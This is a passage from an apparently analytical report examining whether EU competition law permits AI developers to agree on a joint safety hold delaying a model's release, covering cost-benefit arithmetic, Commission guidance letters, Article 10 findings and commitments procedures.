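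The expected benefit, which is the reduction in probability multiplied by the loss, is €500 million. This equals the cost of delay, so the hold breaks even for the EU as a whole.

Customers do worse if an attack would affect them no more than anyone else. Ten million customers in a population of 450 million would then receive one forty-fifth of the benefit but bear the entire burden of waiting.

| Reduction in probability | Expected loss avoided (€ million) | Net result for everyone in the EU (€ million) | Net result for customers alone (€ million) |
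|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 25,000 | +24,500 | +56 |
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | +4,500 | −389 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 0 | −489 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | −450 | −499 |

If the hold reduces the probability of an attack by 1 in 100, it is worth €4.5 billion to the EU but still fails the fair-share condition as the Commission interprets it. Customers break even only if the reduction is at least 4.5 percentage points, or about 1 in 22, which is 45 times the threshold for society. Having more customers would not change their threshold if each also lost €50 by waiting.

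The members can estimate the cost of delay from their sales, and past epidemics give some idea of the loss. They have no comparable record for the probability that an attempt would succeed, and two honest experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten. If an opponent's expert persuades the court that the probability is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10, the hold goes from breaking even to losing €450 million.

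The members might try to compensate by assuming a worse attack. If the loss were €50 trillion, a hundred times larger, the hold would break even for society at a probability of 1 in 100,000 and for customers at about 1 in 2,200. A court should distrust this argument, because assuming a large enough loss would justify any agreement. It would probably insist on evidence for the probability before giving much weight to the size of the loss.

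### Getting certainty beforehand

A legal defence that depends on such figures is a poor basis for a multi-billion-euro decision. Hua and Belfield warn that legal uncertainty can deter companies from cooperating even if no authority ever investigates them. Developers therefore have good reason to ask the Commission for its view first.

Companies could ask the Commission for an informal *guidance letter*. The Commission issued none until 2020, when it approved two forms of cooperation in health care during the pandemic, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody's *A turning point for sustainability cooperation under competition law*. A 2022 notice made letters easier to obtain for "novel or unresolved questions" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector*, 2025). The Commission issued the first two letters under that notice on 9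 July 2025.

One informal guidance letter went to APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk group. According to the European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026), it and other operators wanted to buy electric container-handling equipment together and set minimum technical specifications for it. Squire Patton Boggs' *European Commission Issues Informal Guidance On A Sustainability Agreement* reports that each operator may still buy independently, that the joint volume is capped, and that the operators exchange little information. The letter is valid for five years. The law firm Steptoe's *Guidance in Uncharted Territory* adds that the scheme was open to all operators and that its environmental aims were credible and quantifiable.

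The other letter concerned car manufacturers that wanted to negotiate jointly for licences to patents needed for connected cars. Steptoe reports that the Commission saw no restriction of competition as long as the group kept to strict conditions, and that the German competition authority had already approved the plan for Germany in 2024.

The developers' question is novel, but neither letter approved a promise to keep a finished product off the market, and the port operators could prove their gains far more easily than the developers could. A consortium that asked about a shared test, or about separate contracts with an evaluator, would have a better chance of a favourable letter than one that asked about a majority vote. Either would have to disclose its plan to the authority that could later fine its members. Even a favourable letter is non-binding and gives no immunity, as Paul Hastings'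 *Is Coordination Between Competitors Sustainable Under EU Antitrust Law* points out, so a rival could still sue in a national court.

A *finding of inapplicability* under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 would offer much more, because it can confirm that an agreement meets the conditions of Article 101(3), and national courts and authorities may not contradict it. But the Commission makes such findings only on its own initiative, and it made none in the first twenty years it had the power. EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024) counts 225 enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024, all of which found an infringement or accepted commitments. A joint safety hold by the world's leading AI developers would be as good a reason as any to use Article 10 for the first time, since an unclear answer could lead to deaths by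 deterring a hold that is needed or allowing one that is not.

Firms can offer *commitments* under Regulation 1/2003 only after the Commission has opened a case and told them its preliminary concerns. Commitments are changes that the Commission can make binding. The consortium might offer to replace its majority vote with an independent evaluator and never to exchange test results. If the Commission accepted, it would close the case without a fine and without deciding whether the original agreement was unlawful. A national court could still find an infringement.

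The commitments procedure is also relatively lengthy, according to the European Commission's own evaluation, and the Commission is considering changes as part of its revision of the regulation. If developers waited for a decision before agreeing to hold back a particular model, that model would probably go on sale before the decision was made.
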